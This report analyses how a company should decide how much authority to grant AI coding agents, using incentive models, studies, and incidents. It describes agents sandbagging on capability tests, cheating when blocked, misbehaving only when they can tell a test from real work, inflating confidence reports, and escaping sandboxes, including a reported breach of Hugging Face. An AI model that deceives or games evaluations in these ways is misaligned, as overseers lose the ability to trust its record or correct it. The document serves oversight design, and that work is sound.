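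If the more capable agent has the smaller bias, the principal wants to give it a $90 limit and the other agent a $60 limit. The more capable agent has no reason to hide its ability, because that would lower its limit, and the less capable one can't fake higher ability. The principal therefore does as well as if she knew which agent she had. Her average squared error is 417, compared with 468 under the best single limit for both.

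If the more capable agent has the larger bias, the principal would like to limit it to $60 and allow the less capable one $80. But under that rule, the more capable agent benefits from appearing less capable, because it then gets the $80 limit. That raises the average squared error to 490, so the principal would do better to ignore the test and set one limit of about $71 for both, which gives an error of 468. Bergemann and colleagues prove that when bias rises with capability, no rule based on results beats the best single limit.

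Both results hold because a workable rule can never lower the limit as demonstrated capability rises. This condition does not constrain a principal who wants to raise the limit, but if she wants to lower it, the best she can do is keep it level. When moderately capable agents are the most biased, the best rule keeps the limit level across a middle range and raises it for agents that demonstrate very high capability.

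### Which rule should the company choose?

The company can apply the same reasoning to narrow and broad access. Suppose its agent is equally likely to be quick to cheat or mostly honest, and one type is the better programmer. A hard test separates them if both try. Both prefer broad access, and each gets blocked on 60% of large tasks, usually by a missing file or a contradictory requirement that skill can't fix. With the payoffs used earlier, the average value per task is as follows.

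| Rule | The better programmer is mostly honest | The better programmer is quick to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow access for both | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Broad access for both | −0.44 | −0.44 |
| Broad access only after a high score | 0.36 | −0.6 |
| Broad access only after a low score | −0.44 | −0.44 |

If the better programmer is mostly honest, rewarding high scores is worth 0.36, the same as knowing the agent's type. If the better programmer is quick to cheat, no rule is worth more than giving both agents narrow access. Rewarding low scores fails in either case, because both agents then score low.

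The company must know which column of the table describes its situation. *ImpossibleBench* and Ghosh's study provide conflicting evidence on whether stronger models cheat more. A company that picks the wrong column and rewards high scores gets the worst figure in the table.

The proofs also assume that capability determines bias exactly. If the two are only loosely related, the company can still reward high scores. But if it starts from even odds that the agent is mostly honest, it should do so only when a mostly honest agent is more than five times as likely to pass as one that is quick to cheat. If 60% of mostly honest agents could pass and 20% of those quick to cheat could, a pass raises the odds of honesty to only 3 to 1. That is below the required 5 to 1, so the company should keep access narrow.

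Some developers' safety policies resemble the rule that rewards low scores. Bergemann and colleagues quote versions from 2024 and 2025 in which Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI tie deployment or safeguards to measured capability. Treating more capable models more strictly is sensible because they can do more damage, but it gives a model that acts to avoid restrictions a reason to score low. To remove this incentive, a developer would have to find evidence of capability that the model can't suppress, or apply the stricter safeguards to models with low scores too. It can't remove the incentive by relaxing the rules for dangerous models.

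### The more a score counts, the less it measures

How far an agent underperforms depends on how much its score affects what happens next. Tian shows this with an agent of ability η that can choose any score a from 0 to η. Falling short costs it (η − a)² / 2. The principal uses the score with probability ω, in which case each extra point lowers the chance of later deployment by ν. If the agent values deployment at B and discounts the future by a factor δ, its best score is

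a = η − δBων

or zero if this is negative.

For example, let η = 0.9, δ = 1, B = 0.5 and ν = 0.4. The agent scores 0.9 if the principal ignores the score, 0.8 if she uses it half the time, and 0.7 if she always uses it. The test records the agent's performance perfectly in all three cases, so a more accurate test would not help.

If every agent values deployment equally, each understates its ability by the same amount, so their ranking stays correct as long as no score reaches zero. But agents that care more about deployment understate their ability more. If the principal always uses the score, an agent with ability 0.9 and B = 1 scores 0.5, while one with ability 0.7 and B = 0.25 scores 0.6. The principal would rank the less able agent higher, and she has no independent way to know B.

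The same incentive helps the principal if better performance brings more access. In another of Tian's examples, two agents compete for one later deployment. Each makes an effort now that it would otherwise avoid, without being paid for the effort itself, because doing so raises its chance of being chosen.

Tian's framework also gives a reason to widen an agent's control in stages. At first, the principal gives most types less control than she would if she knew their type, because giving weaker types more control would tempt stronger types to pose as weaker ones, and she would have to pay them more not to. This shortfall shrinks each period by a factor that depends on how persistent the agent's type is. If the factor is one half, an eighth of the shortfall remains after three periods. It shrinks because what the agent privately knew at the start matters less over time, even if the principal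 learns nothing from the agent's record. If the agent's actions are hidden too, a further shortfall can remain. However, the result relies on payments to the agent, and it is unclear what a company could offer a vendor's model as payment.

### Agents that cannot tell a test from real work

*Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) studies what a principal gains if the agent cannot tell a test from the real task and does not remember earlier tests. The agent is either aligned or misaligned. A misaligned agent gains R if the principal deploys it and it misbehaves, loses 1 if it is deployed and behaves well, and gets nothing if it is not deployed.

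If the agent recognises the tests, they are worthless, because both types pass. If it doesn't, a misaligned agent faces a dilemma. Always behaving well gets it deployed but never gets it what it wants, while always misbehaving means it never gets deployed. Its best strategy is to behave well some of the time. If the principal deploys only agents that behave well in all N tests, a misaligned agent should behave well with probability

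p = (N / (N + 1)) × (R / (R + 1))

The table shows the result for R = 9.

| Number of tests | How often a misaligned agent behaves well | Chance that it passes every test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 45% |
| 10 | 82% | 13% |
| 40 | 88% | 0.6% |

More tests make a misaligned agent behave better in each one, but they also give it more chances to fail, and the second effect is larger. With enough tests, the principal can exclude almost every misaligned agent without excluding any aligned ones, which always pass.

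The principal may prefer not to exclude misaligned agents. However many tests there are, a misaligned agent with R = 9 is willing to behave well up to 90% of the time. By setting the pass mark just below that, the principal can make the agent behave well almost 90% of the time after deployment too. If she gains 1 from good behaviour and loses 1 from bad, and aligned and misaligned agents are equally likely, her expected payoff is close to 0.9, compared with 0.5 if she excludes every misaligned agent.

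The company has more to lose, and its payoffs make broad access better than narrow access only if the agent behaves well on at least 92% of tasks. Deploying a misaligned agent could therefore be worthwhile only if R exceeded 11.5, so the company should exclude an agent with R = 9.

Keeping such an agent well behaved also requires the principal to commit to enforcing the pass mark. Once she knows that even a misaligned agent behaves well nearly 90% of the time, she will want to deploy it whatever its score. An agent that expects this has no reason to behave well. Chen and colleagues prove that without this commitment she can get no more than she would by excluding every misaligned agent, which is 0.5 in this example.

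Commitment matters even more if the agent remembers its tests. The principal can then choose the number of tests at random, so that the agent is unsure whether it is still being tested. If she can commit to this plan, it works as well in the long run as it would with an agent that forgets its tests. But the plan sometimes requires her to deploy the agent at a point where a misaligned one would certainly misbehave. Without commitment, she will deploy it then only if she was already willing to deploy it without any tests, so the tests are useless to her.

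Exclusion still works when the agent can partly tell tests from real work, provided there are enough tests and anything the agent might notice at work also appears in a fixed minimum share of them. For example, if the agent misbehaves only when it sees what looks like real customer data, and 1% of tests contain such data, it has a 5% chance of passing 300 tests. If no test contains such data, it passes them all.

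The scheme suits only tasks that the tester can imitate without real consequences and whose results the tester can judge. Chen and colleagues expect that the most valuable work will often be the hardest to imitate or judge. The impossible repairs planted in the company's ordinary queue come fairly close to meeting these conditions, but overnight work with access to a real database is much harder to imitate. The analysis also leaves out the possibility that the principal will replace an agent that fails with another that has the same aims. A misaligned agent that expects this has less reason to behave well.

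### Reported confidence

A company might ask the agent how confident it is about each task instead of setting one rule for all tasks. The agent could work alone when it reports at least a 90% chance of success, and otherwise ask an engineer. This gives the agent an incentive to make tasks look easy so that it can work alone, which is the opposite of an incentive to underperform.

Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, study an agent that is rewarded both for accurate confidence reports and for approved work. Let p be its true chance of success, r the confidence it reports and r₀ the approval threshold. An inaccurate report costs it w_C × (r − p)², and approval gains it w_A × R, where R is the reward for the task and the two w's are weights. If p is below the threshold, the agent does better by reporting r₀ whenever

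w_A × R > w_C × (r₀ − p)²

For a task with a 70% chance of success and a 90% threshold, the right-hand side is only 0.04 × w_C. With equal weights, the agent gains by exaggerating whenever the task reward is above 0.04.

The paper's main theorem shows that an agent cannot always choose the most useful action, report its confidence accurately and also work without human approval if some of its best actions fall below the threshold. It can achieve any two of these if every task has a safer version that clears the threshold. The impossibility follows almost directly from the definitions, since an accurate report on a risky task does not clear the threshold. The condition for exaggeration is more useful to the company because it shows how little reward for autonomy is enough to distort the reports.

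Small exaggerations are hard to detect. By the formula that Lovén and colleagues use, it takes about 150 results to detect reports that are 20 percentage points too high, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 5% chance of a miss. It takes about 2,400 to detect reports that are 5 points too high.

An audit that checks only averages can miss the problem. Suppose half of the agent's tasks have a 99% chance of success and half have an 85% chance. If the agent reports 92% for every task, it clears the 90% threshold each time. Its reports match its average success rate, but they don't help the company identify the riskier half.

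Lovén and colleagues propose two solutions, commitment and a separation of roles. Both keep the most useful actions and accurate reports but give up full autonomy, so the company has to accept that the agent will sometimes wait for an engineer.

### Do present agents choose in this way?

These models may overestimate agents. Current agents may have no stable preferences, and an agent with no memory of earlier runs can hardly plan across a series of tests. If so, a low score means only that the task was hard.

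Bergemann and colleagues reply that the models require only coherent behaviour. An agent's "preferences" can be shorthand for stable patterns in its choices, with no claim about what happens inside it. They cite experiments in which GPT's choices often passed economists' standard tests of consistency. They suggest reading their results as conditional on the prompt, since measured preferences can change with it.

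Training can also produce the same behaviour by selection, without the agent planning it. If developers retrain the models they catch misbehaving, the models that remain may be those that misbehave only when unobserved. Similarly, Lovén and colleagues argue that training which rewards both accuracy and approval raises the confidence a model reports, whether or not the model reasons about approval. They report that their predictions held in an experiment with three families of open models. They generated several responses and kept the highest-scoring one, so the experiment supports the claim about selection but doesn't show that any model exaggerated on purpose.

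This reply works better for training than for deployment. A finished model can't respond to a rule it has never seen, and the company's rule won't change the model unless somebody trains on the results. Bergemann and colleagues cite two reports in which models did worse, but those models had learned from their instructions that a high score would lead to restrictions or to removal of the skill. The results of Järviniemi and colleagues, by contrast, are some evidence that models don't weigh consequences consistently.

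The company can check its own agent by giving it the same tasks with different statements about how the scores will be used. If the agent solves 90% of the tasks when told that low scores lead to more access, and 90% when told that high scores do, it is not responding to the stated rule, and its failures are better evidence of difficulty. If the two rates differ widely, the company can't assume that the agent fails because the tasks are difficult.

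Even if the agent doesn't respond to incentives, the vendor will. A vendor whose customers prefer low misbehaviour rates has a reason to test its agents on easy tasks. The rate it reports can be accurate and still mislead the company, which can guard against this by choosing the test tasks itself.

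## How much authority should be granted, and how firmly?

A company that is unsure about its agent can decide how long broad access lasts and how hard it will be to take back, as well as whether to grant it. With the payoffs used so far, a permanent grant makes sense only if the company is more than 83% sure that the agent is mostly honest. For a batch of 100 large tasks, a short trial that the company can stop makes sense even if it is only 36% sure.

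### Scope, duration and the cost of withdrawal

The scope of a permission is what the agent may do and which tools and data it may use. Its duration is how long it lasts before someone has to renew it. The loss from withdrawal is the harm to the company if it ends the permission early, for instance because it has to rebuild a procedure that relied on the agent.

How much authority an agent gets and how firmly it is granted can vary separately. A database password can give an agent broad access for only one night. A contract may let the company stop using the agent at any time, but stopping is expensive if the engineers who used to do the work have left.

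Suppose the company has 100 large tasks. It can keep the agent's access narrow throughout, grant broad access permanently, or grant broad access on trial. In the trial, which is the cheapest of those compared earlier, the company withdraws broad access if the agent misbehaves in any of the first 14 tasks. The table gives the total value of each choice.

| | Quick to cheat | Mostly honest | Average at even odds |
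|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow access | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Broad access for good | −140 | 52 | −44 |
| Broad access on trial | 10.5 | 37.1 | 23.8 |

At even odds, the trial is the best choice and a permanent grant is by far the worst. An agent that is quick to cheat soon loses its access in the trial, so the company ends up 9.5 units worse off than under narrow access, compared with 160 units worse off under a permanent grant. A mostly honest agent passes the trial half the time and then does valuable work on the remaining 86 tasks.

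Economists call the benefit of being able to act on later information option value. A permanent grant of authority has none, because the company cannot act on anything it learns afterwards. Narrow access lets the company grant more later, but that option is worth little as long as the small repairs provide no evidence.

If withdrawing access does enough harm, a trial is no better than narrow access. At even odds, the company withdraws access 74% of the time, so a loss of just over 5 units per withdrawal, about half the damage from one misbehaviour, cancels the trial's whole gain over narrow access. The company should therefore run the trial before it reorganises its work around the agent.

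### Starting with low stakes instead of easy tasks

Cautious companies often start by giving agents small tasks, which can mean either easy tasks or unimportant ones. Easy tasks are safe because they seldom block the agent, but for the same reason companies learn little about the agent from them. Unimportant tasks can be as hard as important ones.

Suppose some of the large tasks concern internal tools that no customer uses. Each is worth 0.5 units and a misbehaviour loses 2 units, but the tasks still block the agent 60% of the time. Broad access for these tasks is worth 0.02 units if the agent is quick to cheat and 0.40 if it is mostly honest. The average is 0.21, slightly more than narrow access, so trying broad access on these tasks loses nothing on average. Each task provides the same evidence as one where a misbehaviour loses 10 units.

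This assumes that the agent behaves the same way when little is at stake as when a lot is. An agent that adjusts its behavior to how its record will be used could behave well until the company trusts it with something important.

The Google DeepMind framework proposed in *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) lists a task's complexity, the severity of a failure and the possibility of undoing the result as separate characteristics. A good first task for the company's agent would be highly complex, but a failure would do little harm and the result would be easy to undo. However, the framework defines complexity as difficulty inherent in the task, while the company needs to know how often the task blocks this particular agent.

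### Revocable permissions and irreversible acts

The company can cancel a password in seconds, but it cannot recover customer data that the agent has already sent elsewhere. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Anthropic judged that this and similar cases had minimal real-world impact, but cutting off a model's web access does not retract a form that someone has already received.

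Withdrawing an agent's access can prevent more harm the sooner a company notices a problem. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, OpenAI tested its new monitoring system by replaying the records of the July break-in through it. In the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. In September, when a model in training reached the live internet, the system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report by the Chinese news site IT之家.

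Those times add up to almost 19 minutes, not counting the time the reviewer needs to decide. An agent that acts every ten seconds could take about 110 actions in that time. Monitoring at this speed could have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, which took more than a day, but it would not stop an agent from deleting a database with one command. Monitoring also takes substantial compute. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the compute overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%.

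Suppose one misbehaviour in 50 does permanent damage, an extra loss of 1,000 units for the company. The average loss per misbehaviour then rises from 10 units to 30. Broad access would be worth −0.44 units per task even if the agent is mostly honest, and no trial would be worthwhile, however quickly the company could withdraw the password. The company would first have to remove irreversible actions from the grant, for instance by requiring an engineer to approve every deletion and message to an outside address.

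### What fifty clean runs are worth

A common rule gives an agent more authority after a clean record. How much evidence that record provides depends on how often the tasks blocked the agent. The table shows the results for 50 runs, starting from even odds.

| How often the tasks block the agent | Chance of 50 clean runs if quick to cheat | The same chance if mostly honest | Odds of "mostly honest" after 50 clean runs | Clean runs needed for odds of 5 to 1 |
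|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 67% | 92% | 1.4 to 1 | 251 |
| 10% | 13% | 67% | 5.2 to 1 | 50 |
| 60% | about one in a million | 8.5% | 78,000 to 1 | 8 |

Fifty clean runs on tasks that block the agent 2% of the time are very weak evidence that it doesn't cheat. Even an agent that cheated every time it got stuck would have a 36% chance of producing them. If the tasks block the agent 60% of the time, eight clean runs are enough to justify broad access. Nobody should take odds of 78,000 to 1 literally, because they depend on one of the two explanations being exactly right. Long before the odds got that high, the company would have more reason to worry about other possibilities, such as an agent that behaves well only during a trial.

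The company should therefore weight each clean run by the difficulty of the task. One clean run on the harder tasks shifts the odds as much as 35 clean runs on the easiest ones. If an agent has clean runs on 40 of the easiest tasks and 5 of the harder ones, the odds that it is mostly honest are 4 to 1. The 5 harder tasks alone would give odds of about 3 to 1.

An agent that misbehaves a few times on hard tasks can be a better choice than one with a spotless record on easy tasks. Two misbehaviours in 50 of the harder tasks leave odds of about 2,000 to 1 that the agent is mostly honest, while the spotless record on easy tasks leaves odds of only 1.4 to 1. A company that insisted on a perfect record would reject the first agent and promote the second. If it tested a mostly honest agent on 50 of the harder tasks, it would reject that agent 91% of the time.

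Another problem with promoting an agent as soon as its last 50 runs are clean is that the agent gets many chances to qualify. An agent that misbehaves in 4% of runs has a 13% chance of completing any particular 50 runs cleanly. But over 500 runs, it has about a 97% chance of having 50 clean runs in a row at some point.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for developers who check results repeatedly and want to stop testing when the results look good enough. The method calculates an upper limit on the probability that the next run will contain a kind of failure that has not appeared before. The limit remains valid however often the developer checks it. If the agent has no failures on record, any failure would be new, so the method also limits the total failure rate. In tests on synthetic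 data and on records of real coding agents, it gave tighter limits than a standard method corrected for repeated checks.

In its basic form, the method requires test tasks drawn at random from the tasks the agent will do once deployed. Li and colleagues extend it to tests with a different mix of tasks, but the tester must account for the difference. A limit calculated from small repairs does not automatically apply to large changes, even though both are programming.

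A grant of authority should name the class of tasks it covers. A permission for "programming" would let an agent use its record on small repairs to get overnight access to everything else. The company can define the class by features that an engineer can check, such as which systems the task involves, how long similar tasks took and whether the requirements are complete. It cannot define the class by how often the tasks block the agent, because it doesn't know this in advance.

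### Do existing permission schemes record difficulty?

Researchers and companies have proposed many ways to decide how much authority an agent gets. Few of these methods have test results, and those results seldom concern misbehaviour by a working agent.

| Scheme | What the agent's authority depends on | Where difficulty comes in | Test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels of autonomy | How much a user has to be involved | Through the choice of test tasks | None, a proposal |
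| Promotion by skill | How often people correct the agent's work | The promotion formula has no term for it | A small pilot that did not test promotion |
| Permissions by task | The description of the task | The classifier predicts needed permissions, not difficulty | 100 synthetic tasks |
| Continuous authorisation | Evidence that still applies to current conditions | It could be one of those conditions | Tests with a simulated broker |
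| Shared risk budget | The estimated risk of each irreversible step | The risk estimate has to reflect it | Proofs and simulations |
| Labels on powerful tools | Nothing, because the labels only inform the agent | The experiment varied whether tools failed | 27,456 runs with eight models |

Feng and colleagues define five levels of autonomy by whether the user acts as an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. They propose that an independent body issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, tools and environment. The developer would have to renew the certificate if any of these changed.

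To find an agent's level, a tester would give it tasks without help, then add help each round until its success rate passed a threshold. But the company's agent might need no help with small repairs and constant help with large changes, so a certificate based on the repairs would overstate how independently it can work on other tasks. The agent could also pass some tests by cheating. A certificate would be more useful if it listed the tested tasks and how often the agent got stuck on them.

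#### Promotion by skill

*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) gives an agent a separate level of authority for each skill. The agent first only observes, then drafts work in a sandbox, then proposes work that a person must approve, and finally works alone under monitoring. For the later promotions, the share of outputs that people correct must be below a fixed limit and lower than it was three review periods earlier. A person must also approve each promotion, but the system demotes the agent automatically if the correction rate rises too high.

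A real strength of automatic demotion is that it makes authority easy to withdraw. But the correction rate depends on both the agent's quality and the difficulty of the work. Suppose people correct an output only when the agent has misbehaved, and the system demotes any agent whose correction rate exceeds 3%. An agent that is quick to cheat might have a rate of only 0.8% on repairs that block it 2% of the time, so it keeps its authority there. A mostly honest agent with a rate of 4.8% on large tasks loses its authority on them, even though it is the better agent.

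A manager can meet the requirement of a falling correction rate by giving the agent easier work. Read literally, the requirement also bars an agent that never needs correction from promotion, because its rate cannot fall below zero.

Weber and Taneja recognise that a low correction rate can mean that reviewers have stopped paying attention, and recommend testing them with planted cases. The company could plant impossible repairs to test both the reviewers and the agent. The pilot used 40 to 60 prompts per condition, with a language model scoring the quality of the answers. The average score rose from 0.72 to 0.96 after the system learned an expert's working methods, but the pilot did not test whether the promotion rule gives authority to the right agents.

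#### Permissions by task

In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) tested a system that gives an agent only the permissions its current task seems to need. A small language model predicts from the task description which of 15 possible permissions those are, and the agent gets only the ones that its department's role also allows. Noyan trained the model on 500 invented office tasks and tested it on 100 more.

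Limits based on the department's role removed 27.9% of the exposure the agent would have with all 15 permissions, with more dangerous permissions weighted more heavily. Adding the model raised this to 84.4%. A third layer of rules against dangerous combinations, such as reading a database and sending external email, didn't reduce exposure further when the model was working.

However, this measure also counts permissions that the agent needed. The combined system withheld at least one necessary permission in 23% of the test tasks. Before the experiment, Noyan had decided that a system fit for practical use must withhold necessary permissions in fewer than 10% of tasks and have a precision of at least 0.90. None of the tested settings met both conditions.

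Withholding a permission can prevent an agent from finishing a task honestly. Suppose an agent that is quick to cheat works on repairs where it is blocked 2% of the time, and the system withholds a necessary permission in 23% of them. The agent would then be blocked about 25% of the time, and its rate of attempted misbehaviour would rise from 0.8% to 9.8%. Even if the narrower permissions stopped 84% of these attempts, the agent would still complete about 1.5%, nearly twice the rate before the restriction. Noyan did not run agents on the tasks, so nobody knows whether this would happen. The obvious precaution is to let the agent ask for a missing permission so that it can continue honestly.

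#### Continuous authorisation

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) proposes recalculating an agent's authority whenever something relevant changes, but never raising it above a ceiling set by the principal. Evidence counts only if it is both valid and applicable to current conditions. For example, if a company tested a trading agent in calm markets and the market then becomes volatile, the test results are still accurate, but they no longer justify letting the agent trade alone. The system might then lower the agent's trading limits or require approval for each order.

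The system also numbers each version of the agent's authority. If the agent's limit falls while an order is waiting in a queue, the software that executes orders can detect that the approval has an old number and reject the order. Under ordinary withdrawal, an action that someone approved earlier can still go ahead.

The distinction between valid and applicable evidence fits the company's problem, because fifty clean repairs are valid evidence but do not apply to work that blocks the agent much more often. The company could let the agent act without approval only on tasks that resemble the tested ones. Shajari tested the system only in simulated trading, which shows that the software can enforce such rules but not that the rules prevent harm.

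### A budget for irreversible steps

Some agents divide their work among sub-agents, which can start further sub-agents. *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (Wang, 2026) proposes letting them explore freely in a sandbox while they share a single risk budget, such as a 5% chance of catastrophe. When a sub-agent asks to do something irreversible, or for access that would allow it, the system estimates the risk and deducts it from the budget, or refuses if too little is left.

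Wang proves that the total chance of catastrophe then stays within the budget, however many sub-agents there are and even if their failures are related. The proof works because the chance of at least one failure cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances. It also requires each risk estimate to account for all the information the system used to select the request.

An agent can consider more options if only irreversible steps count against its budget. In a simulation, each candidate solution that counted used up one percentage point. When every candidate counted, the agent could compare only 5 before the budget ran out. When only the chosen one counted, comparing 14 was best, and the average result was 5.75% better.

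Task difficulty causes trouble for the requirement about selection. In Wang's example, half of the sub-agents carry no risk and half carry a risk of 2r, so the average risk is r. If only the risky half ask for authority, the true risk of each request is 2r, and a system that counts each request as r will exceed its risk budget.

The company could make this error on a larger scale. Suppose its sub-agents misbehave in 4% of tasks overall, but ask for the database password only when they are stuck. When they ask, the probability that they misbehave is 40% if they are quick to cheat and 8% if they are mostly honest. A system that counted each request as a 4% risk would underestimate the risk by a factor of ten in the first case and two in the second. To estimate the risk correctly, the company would again have to separate the agents' propensity to misbehave from the difficulty of their tasks.

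Wang also calculates the risk of catastrophe when sub-agents can pass their authority on and there is no budget. If each sub-agent with authority has a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe and passes authority to 0.6 others on average, the total chance is 1.2%. If each passes it to 1.4 others, the total is 52%, because the chain may never end. Cutting each sub-agent's risk to 0.001% then lowers the total only to 51%. Real chains are finite, so the exact figures matter less than the general advice to limit how freely sub-agents can pass authority on.

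### Telling the agent how powerful its tools are

An agent with broad access can still choose to use less of it. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 544 tasks, such as changing an employee's manager in a company's records. Each task came with three ordinary tools and three with far more power than necessary, for instance because they bypassed the usual checks. Any of the six could complete the task. In the main experiment, each ordinary tool failed once with a temporary error and worked on the second attempt.

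The agents had permission to use all six tools, so using a powerful one was not misbehaviour as defined here. But the experiment shows how agents respond to an obstacle. Three of the models also did the tasks without the errors. Qwen3-8B used a powerful tool in 8.1% of tasks without the errors, and used one before trying all the ordinary tools in 56.6% of tasks with them. The figures for Qwen3-30B-A3B were 6.1% and 63.4%. For Llama-3.1-8B, both were 12.9%.

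Labelling each tool with its level of power reduced this early use of powerful tools. The largest fall was in Qwen3.5-397B, from 38.4% to 19.1%. Labels that gave only irrelevant information, the tool's typical response time, did not reduce it in any model. But in most models, the power labels mainly delayed the use of powerful tools. The agents tried each ordinary tool once, then used a powerful one instead of retrying an ordinary one.

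An instruction to use the least powerful tool and to retry after an error worked better, especially with the labels. With both the instruction and the labels, Qwen3.5-397B completed 51.1% of tasks without a powerful tool, up from 18.8%. Qwen3-30B-A3B still used a powerful tool in 67.5% of tasks, compared with 6.1% when the ordinary tools did not fail. Reliable tools therefore reduced this model's use of powerful tools far more than labels and instructions together.

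Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely used a powerful tool too early (1.5%), but it completed only 19.9% of the tasks. It usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. A company that gives agents more authority based on how many tasks they complete would count this caution as failure. The instruction raised its completion rate to 32.0%, with early use of powerful tools below 1%, so it is better to tell such an agent that it may retry than to give it more authority.

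### What the leading laboratories require

The developers of the most capable models also have to decide when to widen access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes three stages of access. OpenAI first trains and tests a model in a sandbox, then lets employees use it for practical work, and finally releases it to outside users. Before a model can move to the next stage, a safety review must assess whether the protections are sufficient for its capabilities and the access it would have.

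Capability can trigger stricter protections at any stage. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, meaning it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. Two models that reach this threshold may still need different restrictions because they may differ in how often they would try to do damage.

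OpenAI also tests its sandbox by having teams of its strongest models try to escape. Because the models have been told to try, the share of attempts that fail estimates e, the difficulty of misbehaving. This helps in deciding whether a sandbox is strong enough, but it provides no estimate of q, the propensity to misbehave, because an agent that escapes when instructed to might never do so on its own. Reviewers who relied on this test would need other evidence about propensity, such as results from impossible tasks.

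Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a review process for models before internal use and assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately. It also lists as a limitation that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly as models grow. If they do, a laboratory cannot base a new model's authority on an older model's record, even if both have the same name and do the same work.

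The laboratories' commitments vary in firmness. After the internet breach in September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, relays Nathan Calvin's criticism that the latest version of Anthropic's safety policy abandons its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Calvin also objects that a separate compliance framework contains no binding rules on internal use. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied with a list of costly steps the company had taken, including a delay to its Mythos model. These steps are evidence of what Anthropic has been willing to do, but they do not commit it to doing the same again.

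Outside assessors can make it harder for a developer to relax its standards unnoticed. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would independently evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. To judge a model's tendency to misbehave, the assessors will need to choose the tasks themselves or see how often the developer's tasks blocked the model.
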